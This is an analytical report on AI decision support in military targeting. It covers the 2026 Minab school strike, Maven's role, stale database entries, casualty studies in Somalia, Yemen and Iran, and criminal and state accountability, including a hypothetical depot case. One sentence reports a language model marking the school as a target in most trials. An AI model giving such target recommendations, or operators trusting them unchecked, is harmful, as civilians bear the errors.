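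The EU ruling gives passengers a better chance. An authority need not disclose its exact criteria while it is still handling a case, but it must give passengers enough understanding of how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs operate. Passengers must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake. In those cases the judge can still look for a mistake, but without help from the passenger, who may know the most about it.

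In some countries, an oversight body inspects the records on a person's behalf. Gobert, a legal scholar at the University of Namur, explains that Belgians must go through such a body to exercise their rights over data held by the police. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to challenge the body's conclusion in court. This matters because a reply that only confirms the body has made the necessary checks doesn't tell people whether the police held wrong data about them.

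Secrecy also hides errors from the agency itself. If people don't know they are on a watchlist, few will complain, and managers may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the list is accurate. An oversight body could find these errors by checking a random sample of entries against evidence that the software did not use. If it found ten errors among 100 entries, the error rate for the whole list would probably be between 5 and 18 percent. The agency would then have to look for similar mistakes in the rest of the list. It would also have to send corrections to every office that had copied the entries, because otherwise another agency's computer could flag the same person again.

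## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town of 80,000 people in southern Iran, and killed about 120 pupils. An American analyst had apparently noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the correction never reached the database that targeting staff used.

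The Pentagon has published no findings, so the detailed accounts come from news reports. Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 relies on unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarise Bloomberg's investigation. Other outlets attribute the same details to the Los Angeles Times or The Washington Post, but these details probably have the same origin and so add little confirmation.

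The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts, issued its report in the same month. It used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission's evidence included press reports about the US inquiry, so its findings are not fully independent of what unnamed officials told journalists.

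### From naval compound to school

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which showed that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. By 2026 the school had 403 pupils. The UN mission found that it was clearly identifiable as a school, with no sign of military use.

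US intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Bloomberg's sources, an analyst noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. If so, the US military had almost seven years to copy the correction into the main database.

### How the building became a target

Accounts differ on what US forces thought they were attacking. In March, one person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. A second mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two. The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds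 to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. These accounts could all be true if the old database entry made the building look military and a later report about the commander made the strike seem urgent. The target file would show whether this happened.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven in the wider campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. But no public evidence establishes that Maven first proposed the school. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing The Washington Post, says that hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, and that it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Officials had been preparing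 targets in Iran for years, so a person may have nominated the building long before it appeared in Maven.

The Decoder repeats reports that Claude suggested targets on the first day, but those reports don't identify the school as one of them. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting targets.

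The human review is the least clear stage. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report from July, which said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and hostile to the United States, but the claim comes from CNN. Both accounts could be true if commanders waived the warnings for a whole list and analysts further down never saw them. The faults are different, though, because Bloomberg's sources describe a warning that Maven didn't give, while CNN describes database warnings that commanders overrode.

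### The strike and the number of dead

Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, and survivors described two strikes. An Associated Press investigation confirmed at least one strike. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base next door. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

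The reported death toll varies by date and source. Iranian state media gave at least 175 in early March and later 168, which the UN human rights chief, Türk (2026), repeated as "reported". The UN mission used a count of 156, including 120 pupils, which Minab's prosecutor had announced on 9 April, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) divides the same total into 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. It lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although many accounts call the school a girls' school. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths, identified victims by name and counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Bloomberg's figure of 123 covers only children. The prosecutor and Airwars worked separately from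 the early press totals and their counts differ by one, so a total slightly above 150 seems the most reliable.

### What the Pentagon and Palantir have said

US officials have not formally accepted responsibility, but in May Cooper told the House of Representatives that the impact was linked to an American attack. According to Airwars, officials described it as "correlated" with strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the United States would "never target civilian targets". In June, President Trump cited an investigation and said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

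Reports in July conflicted on how far the inquiry had got. Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, accused the administration of withholding a finished investigation. Six days later the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had failed for months to start the final phase (*Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike*, 2026). Investigators may have finished gathering facts while a senior officer's review had not begun, which would explain both reports. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had not released its conclusions, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

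White House spokesperson Anna Kelly dismissed the UN report, saying that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department does not consider the findings credible because it sees the Human Rights Council as biased. Neither reply addresses how staff verified the building.

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. This is a fair point about the database, which the government maintains. But it doesn't settle whether Maven showed users how old the entry was, or what Palantir and the military had told users about Maven's checks. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the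 intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. So before the strike, Maven probably either lacked such a check or had a weaker one.

### Where a check could have stopped the error

| Stage | Standing of the evidence | Check that could have stopped the error | Is it known to have existed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site becomes a school | Found by the UN mission; visible in satellite images | Regular re-examination of every listed site | One analyst noticed changes; no schedule is public |
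| The main database keeps the old entry | Reported from unnamed officials | Automatic transfer of corrections between systems | No; the two systems were reportedly unconnected |
| The building joins the target list | Reported from unnamed officials; its label is disputed | A block on nominations that rest on old evidence | Warnings reportedly existed, but commanders could bypass them |
| Maven processes the target | Officially confirmed for the campaign, not for the school | An alert when records conflict or are old | Some staff reportedly expected one |
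| People review the target | The UN mission found verification inadequate; details come from unnamed officials | Comparison of new and old satellite images | Analysts could do it; whether anyone asked is unclear |
| A commander approves it | Reported from one unnamed person; the approver is unknown | A file that shows the date and origin of each claim | Not public |
| Missiles hit the school | US link officially acknowledged; US responsibility found by the UN mission | A last look at the site before launch | Not public |

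The no-strike list would have helped only if the school was on it. If the list drew on the same outdated records, it would have contained the same mistake. A final check of a recent image before the strike would have depended less on those records. The missiles hit during classes, so the image might have shown children or parents, though not if everyone was indoors.

### Stale data, software, time or staff

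Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the strongest case that the data would have misled anyone. Reviewers with an outdated file had little reason to doubt the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. But the comparison Semafor describes would probably have revealed the wall and the new entrance, so the data did not make the strike inevitable.

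Investigators could test this explanation by having analysts check a random sample of other targets from the same database against fresh images. Suppose they examined 200 sites that had reached the last stage of review and found 20 outdated entries. If the staff had removed 18 of them, the process usually worked and something specific went wrong in Minab. If the staff had removed none, the process could not catch such errors, and the school was one of several likely mistakes.

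Maven's logs should contain evidence of any reliance on the software, such as whether reviewers opened the underlying records and how long they spent on them. Training material could show whether someone had told them that Maven checked for old data. The best comparison would be with similar sites that analysts reviewed outside Maven. If those analysts asked for new images more often than Maven's users did, the software probably made its users less careful. If they asked just as rarely, that would support Semafor's explanation.

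Bloomberg's sources also blamed the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. If the school had been on the target list since 2020, staff had years to check it, and the rush can explain only why the final review was poor. Time pressure is a much better explanation if the school was one of the hundreds of late additions. A higher error rate among the late additions than among older targets would also point to time pressure.

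The evidence about missing staff is weaker. Officials mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff, but it is unclear from the summaries of Bloomberg's report whether any of them would have reviewed this target. Their job descriptions and earlier target files would show this. Their absence would matter less if they wrote policy or investigated past strikes than if they checked target lists for schools.

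The four explanations can all be true at once. Suppose two independent checks each catch 80 percent of outdated entries. Together they let through four in 100, but if haste or staff cuts remove one check, 20 in 100 get through. The outdated entry and the missing check would then both be causes of the error. The public evidence best supports the outdated entry as the starting point and the failure to look at the building again as the reason it led to a strike. How much Maven contributed to that failure remains uncertain. If staff skipped a check because they thought the software did it, the mistake involved both humans and AI, although Semafor's headline contrasts the two.

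### Comparing targets with public maps

A simple remedy would be software that compares the coordinates of every proposed target with public maps and warns of any school, clinic or place of worship nearby. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site. A map made by local people or a commercial company is also less likely to repeat an error in a US intelligence database.

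Checking the flagged targets would take little staff time. If the software flagged 150 of 1,000 targets because a protected place lay within 100 metres, and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the checks would take 75 staff-hours, which seven people could complete in one 12-hour shift. In Minab, a 100-metre radius would probably have flagged parts of the naval base as well as the school. Those extra warnings would have been useful because anyone planning to bomb the base needed to know that several hundred children were next door.

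Public maps also have gaps. If they show 80 percent of schools, the comparison misses one in five, so the lack of a warning can't count as evidence that a building is military. An enemy could label a missile depot as a school on a map that anyone can edit. A warning should therefore lead to a check with new images rather than an automatic ban. The military would also need to keep its own copy of the maps, because looking up targets online could reveal them.

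No public account shows that Central Command made this comparison automatically before the strike. Investigators could test the idea by comparing the maps as they stood in February 2026 with the target list from the day of the strike. This would show how many warnings staff would have received and whether any concerned the school. A language model given only photographs would be a poor substitute, given that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in most of Vals AI's trials.

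### Whether the precautions were adequate

Amnesty International concluded in March that US forces had broken international humanitarian law by failing to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026) said only that they appeared to have done so, and called on the United States to investigate the attack as a war crime. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that the law of armed conflict requires militaries to learn from the strike and reform.

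There is a strong case that more checks were feasible. The building could not move, the United States chose when to start the war, and its analysts could compare satellite images. If planners thought the building was a factory or depot, they would have lost little by leaving it off the first day's list. The report that a senior commander was there is a reason against waiting, because he might have left. But comparing two images takes far less time than planning a Tomahawk strike, and officers would still have had to ask who else was in the building.

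The officers' defenders could argue that the law judges them on what they knew, and that their file described a military site. The 2019 correction may never have reached them. That could excuse an individual analyst, but it is a weaker defence for the military as a whole, which must have an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. It is hard to call a system effective if targeting staff can't see a correction for almost seven years after it is made.

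The UN mission went beyond a failure of precautions and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because US forces struck while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out. An Iranian justice official quoted in Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* called the Minab strike deliberate. The mission's finding of recklessness does not go that far, and is compatible with Trump's statement that nobody attacked the school on purpose.

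Awareness of the risk is the hardest part of the mission's finding to judge from outside. An old entry alone shows only that somebody should have checked it. If commanders bypassed warnings, as CNN reported, the case for recklessness is much stronger, but it still depends on what the warnings covered. A general notice that 1 percent of several thousand entries might be out of date would be weak evidence about any one building. A warning attached to this target, or to a group of entries that often proved wrong, would have given commanders a specific reason to order a new image before firing.

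## Whether AI support has reduced civilian harm

The school in Minab was one of thousands of targets, so it can't show whether AI support makes war safer or more dangerous for civilians overall. Supporters expect better intelligence to reduce mistaken strikes. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Critics answer that armed forces with faster targeting software strike more targets. Shoker and Dorsey call the result "mass precision", in which officers can describe each strike as precise while the whole campaign remains very destructive.

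AI support can reduce the civilian harm from each strike and still increase a campaign's total harm, because the total also depends on the number of strikes. For example, a force that carries out 100 strikes a month and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per strike kills 50 civilians a month. If AI support cuts the average to 0.25 but the force now carries out 300 strikes a month, it kills 75. At that average, the total would fall only if the force carried out fewer than 200 strikes a month. A supporter could still defend the larger campaign if the extra strikes shortened the war or replaced shelling that would have killed more people.

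### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct public attempt to measure the effect of AI support on civilian harm is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study of Somalia published on 18 November 2026. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because Katrina Manson reported that Maven's detection models reached Baledogle Airbase, which US special forces used, in that month. Airwars builds its Somalia records from official statements, news reports, social media and military documents that journalists obtained under freedom of information law, as The Intercept (2020) explained when the database opened. The table shows the study's totals, as given by Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

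| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the toll per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, but that part of the result is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in four.

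The bigger difficulty is that the rules changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) gave another explanation, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). It said Somali forces had become more capable and gathered information after raids that helped develop more targets.

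Strikes had already increased before Maven arrived. AFRICOM counted 35 in 2017, nearly all of which must have taken place before the software could have had any effect, and 47 in 2018. There were 48 during President Obama's eight years in office, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. Civilians were also dying under the new rules before Maven arrived. A strike on 12 November 2017 killed three men who had gone out to irrigate their fields, according to an Amnesty International report cited by The Intercept (2019). Amnesty blamed the broadened mandate for creating the conditions for such incidents.

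Strike counts from later years also suggest that the rules affect how often US forces strike. By The Nation's count, US forces carried out 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in President Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven grew more capable throughout, so software alone can't explain the fall under Biden. An AFRICOM spokeswoman linked the latest rise to a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that removed the requirement for White House approval of strikes outside declared war zones, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Maven may still have contributed to the rise, because a command allowed to strike more often also has to find more targets.

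It is unclear how much Maven's early models could have contributed. Manson reports that their detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. But the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there. Information about which strikes used them is classified.

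Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of reduced harm is therefore sound. The study also can't show that Maven increased harm, though the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, could suggest that it did. If the looser rules would have raised the toll to 0.7 deaths per strike without Maven, Maven would have saved lives even though the toll rose.

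One case in the study shows how a correct detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor, who gave his name as Barakat, said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the men in it were civilians, and a less sensitive detector would not have led to the attack.

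### What the official counts leave out

AFRICOM's own figures show very little civilian harm in Somalia. The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, reported that the command accepted four civilian deaths over more than 13 years. All four occurred in the two years after Maven's arrival, for which Airwars counts at least 79. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reported that the Pentagon had also told Congress its operations there caused no civilian casualties in 2017. U.S. Africa Command (2019) acknowledged that it found the first two of the four deaths only after its commander ordered a review of past strikes, partly because of pressure from Amnesty and Congress.

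Airwars' figures are also uncertain, because some of the strikes it attributes to the United States may have been another country's. *Appendix A* (2023) lists 329 likely US strikes from Airwars' Somalia data and notes that AFRICOM had claimed only 245 of them. Removing strikes that weren't American would lower both the number of strikes and the number of deaths, so the rate could rise or fall.

### Gaza, Yemen and Iran

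The other campaigns were much larger, but their counts are even harder to compare.

| Campaign | Strikes | Independent count of civilians killed | Official count | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 | No public total for AI-supported strikes | None for AI-supported strikes; the Health Ministry's total includes fighters | Israel has accepted no civilian death from an AI-assisted strike | Officers describe heavy use; the military disputes parts of their account |
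| Yemen, spring 2025 | More than 1,000 | At least 224 | 153, in three incidents | Computer vision in use in Yemen; share of strikes unknown |
| Iran, from February 2026 | About 13,500 by US forces | Nearly 1,700 in the first 40 days | None published | Maven supported almost all US strikes |

The Yemen figures come from Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars found civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents, while the Pentagon's annual report to Congress accepted three, all of which Airwars had referred to it. The two counts nearly agree in those three cases. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars counts at least 84, and five in a strike on a house, where Airwars had first counted three or four. This agreement gives some reason to trust Airwars' method. The gap between the totals comes mostly from incidents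 that the Pentagon did not accept at all.

For Iran, the count of nearly 1,700 that Shoker and Dorsey cite from Airwars covers a war in which Israel was also bombing the country, so it can't be divided between the two air forces. The World Health Organization's figure of 3,375, reported in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), is a total death toll. The same article reports that in May, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions. He also said the military had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A low official count would therefore be very weak evidence that few civilians were harmed.

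Civilian deaths per strike fell as the use of AI spread, from 0.52 in Somalia after Maven to 0.22 in Yemen and at most about 0.13 in Iran, but this is weak evidence that AI reduced civilian harm because the targets differed. In Somalia, US forces mostly hunted militants who lived and moved among villagers, while many targets in Iran were military installations, where one would expect fewer civilians with or without AI. A few disasters also dominate the averages. Leaving out Ras Isa alone lowers the figure for Yemen from 0.22 to 0.14. Most of the dead at Ras Isa worked at the port, so software that identified the port more accurately would not have saved them.

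Critics can make an equally selective comparison. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an analysis by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which also used Airwars' data and covered 884 air operations. It found that operations in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president it examined. The journalists linked the toll to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much civilian harm commanders may accept, not to software. In Gaza, too, the Israeli military raised its limits on expected civilian deaths in the same weeks that, by officers' accounts, it came to rely on Lavender. Shoker and Dorsey point out that more than 80 percent of Gaza's buildings were damaged or destroyed. That figure covers the whole war, and the software's share of the destruction remains unknown.

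### The Pentagon's tools for protecting civilians

The Pentagon's own evidence, in the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), concerns two tools that show staff where civilians are. The center opened in 2023 and helps commands prevent and investigate civilian harm. It built a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System that adds information about civilian life to the map commanders use. It also developed an AI assistant that draws on the center's guidance and helps staff analyse the same kind of information. During the 18th Airborne Corps' exercise Scarlet Dragon, a pilot version of the assistant connected to Maven cut the time civil affairs staff needed to validate this information by 97 percent.

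The report gives a 97 percent cut in validation time, but no starting time, number of cases or error rate. The figure doesn't show whether staff found more schools and clinics, whether anyone changed a strike as a result, or whether the tool would work in a real war with poor data. As Shoker and Dorsey write, saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, and nobody has independently verified the 97 percent claim.

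Speed could still protect civilians if it let staff check targets they would otherwise skip. Suppose a staff has 100 hours to check 300 targets, 30 of which are next to a school or clinic. At ten hours each, it can check only ten targets, including about one of the 30. At 18 minutes each, it can check all 300. Even if the faster check misses 40 percent of the 30, it finds 18. But this benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time for something else. The Pentagon's report counts that time as staff capacity "for other tasks".

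The organisers of the next exercise could add schools and clinics with wrong or missing labels as test cases, then compare how many the staff find with and without the assistant.

### Nine people instead of forty

The Pentagon cut the center's staff from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, while the center was developing these tools. The annual report calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, but it is closer to 78 percent. Two defense officials told The Intercept in July 2026 that the center still had nine people. Cooper said that Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon also stopped work on a shared database of civilian harm.

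The report says the center has kept critical skills and made progress in each of its tasks. One current official told The Intercept that the Maven layer protected civilians better. Wes Bryant, who ran the center's harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, said most of its remaining work was being "thrown into the wind". Another official doubted that even a fully staffed center would have made much difference, because Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined it.

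Nobody can say how many deaths the missing staff would have prevented, but the staff cuts make it harder to judge the software. If Maven's civilian layer saved lives in Iran while the cuts led to more deaths, the two effects could offset each other in the death toll. The Pentagon will also have less evidence of its own on whether the tools work, because it has fewer people to investigate reports of harm.

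### The missing study

A proper study would need a record of what the software did in each strike, and the US military apparently doesn't keep one that its spokespeople can consult. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped find targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the strike that killed him, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes the technology officer had meant.

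Keeping such a record should be feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and a strike file could include the same information. Researchers would need more detail than a yes or no, including whether the software proposed the target, moved it up a list, estimated the civilian harm or only displayed a map. The file should also record warnings and cancelled strikes, because casualty figures would not show that an officer had called off a strike because of a warning about a school.

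The study would then need comparable strikes without AI, against the same kinds of target, in similar places and under the same rules of engagement. Iran offers few, because Maven supported almost all US strikes there, according to Hudson. The Pentagon could instead give each new function to some commands a few months before others, in random order, and compare the commands during the interval. Small campaigns wouldn't provide enough strikes. Researchers would need almost 700 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change from one harmful strike in seven to one in five, and the Somalia study had 64 in one group and 153 in the other.

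Casualty data would have to come from people outside the command that carried out the strikes, preferably investigators who didn't know which strikes had used AI. They could combine the military's strike coordinates and videos with the witness accounts, photographs and hospital records that groups like Airwars collect. At present neither the military nor these groups have all of this evidence, and AFRICOM stopped publishing its casualty estimates in spring 2025.

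Comparing individual strikes would still miss the harm that comes from carrying out more of them. To measure that harm, researchers would have to estimate how many targets the staff would have found and attacked without the software. A record of who or what first proposed each target would be a starting point, although analysts might have found some of the software's targets themselves a few days later.

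## Who answers for a wrongful action

In a hypothetical case, an official approves a targeting system for fixed sites on the condition that no nomination relies on images more than 30 days old. In summer, the supplier releases a software update that removes the images' dates from the screen, and mentions the change only in the release notes. In September, an analyst complains about the missing dates to the colonel who runs the targeting cell, and the colonel does nothing.

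In October the software scores a tyre depot 0.88 as a rocket store, based on three-year-old photographs. A second analyst nominates the depot after two minutes. A legal adviser reads a summary without dates and advises that the strike is lawful. The colonel approves it as one of 30 targets in an hour. The strike kills 19 people. Displaced families have been living in the depot since spring, and a drone could have photographed their washing lines that afternoon.

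| Who | Legal basis | Proof needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second analyst | War crime of attacking civilians; neglect of duty under military law | Awareness that the people inside might be civilians, or a neglected duty to check | The analyst saw a high score and no dates |
| Legal adviser | Aiding a war crime; military or professional discipline | Knowledge that the advice would help someone commit a crime | Somebody else must have committed a crime |
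| Colonel | War crime; command responsibility; neglect of duty | Awareness of the risk, which the September complaint supports | The colonel can claim to have trusted an approved system |
| Approving official | Aiding a war crime; discipline | Knowledge that staff would use the system to commit crimes | The official had forbidden the use of old images |
| Supplier | Civil liability for a defective product; its staff could face charges of aiding a crime | A defect that caused the deaths | Contractor immunity and secret evidence |
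| State | Law of state responsibility | A breach of the law by its armed forces | Few courts can hear the case |

### State responsibility

The case against the state is legally the simplest. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and the Hague Convention of 1907 contains the same rule for states such as the US that have not joined the Protocol. The victims' side would have to show that the armed forces carried out the strike and broke a rule, here the duty to verify a target, but not that any particular officer was guilty. Blaming the supplier's update would not excuse the state, because its own officers chose to attack.

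Finding a court is much harder. National courts usually grant foreign states immunity for military acts. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2019 the United States completed its withdrawal from a treaty that Iran had used to sue it there. Iran's earlier case over the Vincennes' downing of Iran Air Flight 655 ended in a 1996 settlement, in which the US agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The UN mission's report on Minab is not legally binding, though Gulf News notes that it could eventually support efforts to seek justice in international courts.

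### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

A state can break the law of war without any of its officers committing a crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a commentary from a Dutch research centre for international law, explains that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. A prosecutor also has to prove what the accused was thinking. For the colonel, there are three main possibilities:

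- **Intent.** The colonel wants to kill civilians, or is practically certain that the strike will hit them.
- **Recklessness.** The colonel knows of a substantial and unjustified risk that the people in the depot are civilians, and attacks anyway.
- **Negligence.** The colonel should have noticed the risk but never thought about it.

Negligence is generally not enough for a war crime, and lawyers disagree about recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the strict reading, which excludes recklessness. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, sets out the opposing authorities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary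 on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness as enough for the crime of making civilians the object of attack, and the Yugoslavia tribunal followed that approach in the Galić case. According to The Straits Times, the UN mission on Minab also relied on recklessness, which it distinguished from "mere negligence".

The colonel might therefore be guilty before one court and innocent before another. The best argument for the broader standard is that people who use unreliable software rarely want it to fail, so a rule that requires intent would miss nearly all of them. The main argument against it is that every attack carries some risk of error, so officers could face prosecution for ordinary decisions in war. But recklessness requires a risk that is both substantial and unjustified. Accepting a 2 percent chance of error to strike a crew preparing to fire rockets would probably not be reckless,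 but accepting a 40 percent chance of error to strike a building that a drone could photograph the same day probably would be.

Even the broader standard covers only people who thought about the risk, so an officer who reads the system's test report and approves a doubtful target is easier to convict than one who never opened the report. Armed forces could reduce the advantage of not reading it by making officers read and sign the test results before they use a system.

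### Why reliance on a recommendation makes intent hard to prove

The second analyst can say, "The system gave it 0.88, and I believed it." If that is true, the analyst thought the depot was a rocket store and did not intend to attack civilians. The high score is evidence that this belief was honest. Automation bias strengthens this defence. Coco argues in an earlier article that courts have to take the bias into account when judging an operator's criminal responsibility.

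To answer the defence, a prosecutor needs evidence that the accused had a reason to doubt this recommendation. The September complaint is such evidence against the colonel, who knew that the staff could no longer see how old the images were, but there is nothing similar against the second analyst. The Asser Institute adds that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It finds the failures at Minab so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. That conclusion seems too strong for anyone whose file may have contained no warning, but it is reasonable for someone who overrode one.

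A harder problem arises if the colonel knows that one in ten of the system's recommendations is wrong. If the errors are independent, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 approved targets is wrong.

A prosecutor could argue that the colonel was practically certain to hit civilians that day, which comes close to the knowledge that Article 30 requires. The defence would answer that the crime is directing a particular attack at civilians, and that each of the 30 targets was probably military. The defence probably has the stronger argument under the strict reading, since commanders have always known that some of their attacks would go wrong. Under the broader standard, the 10 percent risk at each target and how easily the colonel could have reduced it both matter.

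### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty because of what subordinates did. According to Coco, the commander must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, known or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or punish them. The Rome Statute goes further for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known". This standard is easier to prove than the intent required of the subordinates.

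The doctrine fits decision support better than autonomous weapons in one respect. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* warns that effective control over a highly autonomous system may be nearly impossible to show, whereas with decision support the colonel plainly controls the analysts. The software itself is not a subordinate, because it can't form an intent or commit a crime.

Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the second analyst honestly believed the score, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent or punish, so the doctrine does not apply, even though 19 people are dead. The result would be different if the colonel knew that analysts were approving targets they recognised as civilians to meet a daily quota. In the depot case, a prosecutor would do better to charge the colonel directly for approving the strike.

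Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on assisting a crime to decision support systems. They prefer this to strict liability, which would make people guilty whatever they knew or intended. Coco says a commander's failure to act could be treated as a separate offence. This could remove the need for a guilty subordinate, but Coco thinks it might require significant changes in the law.

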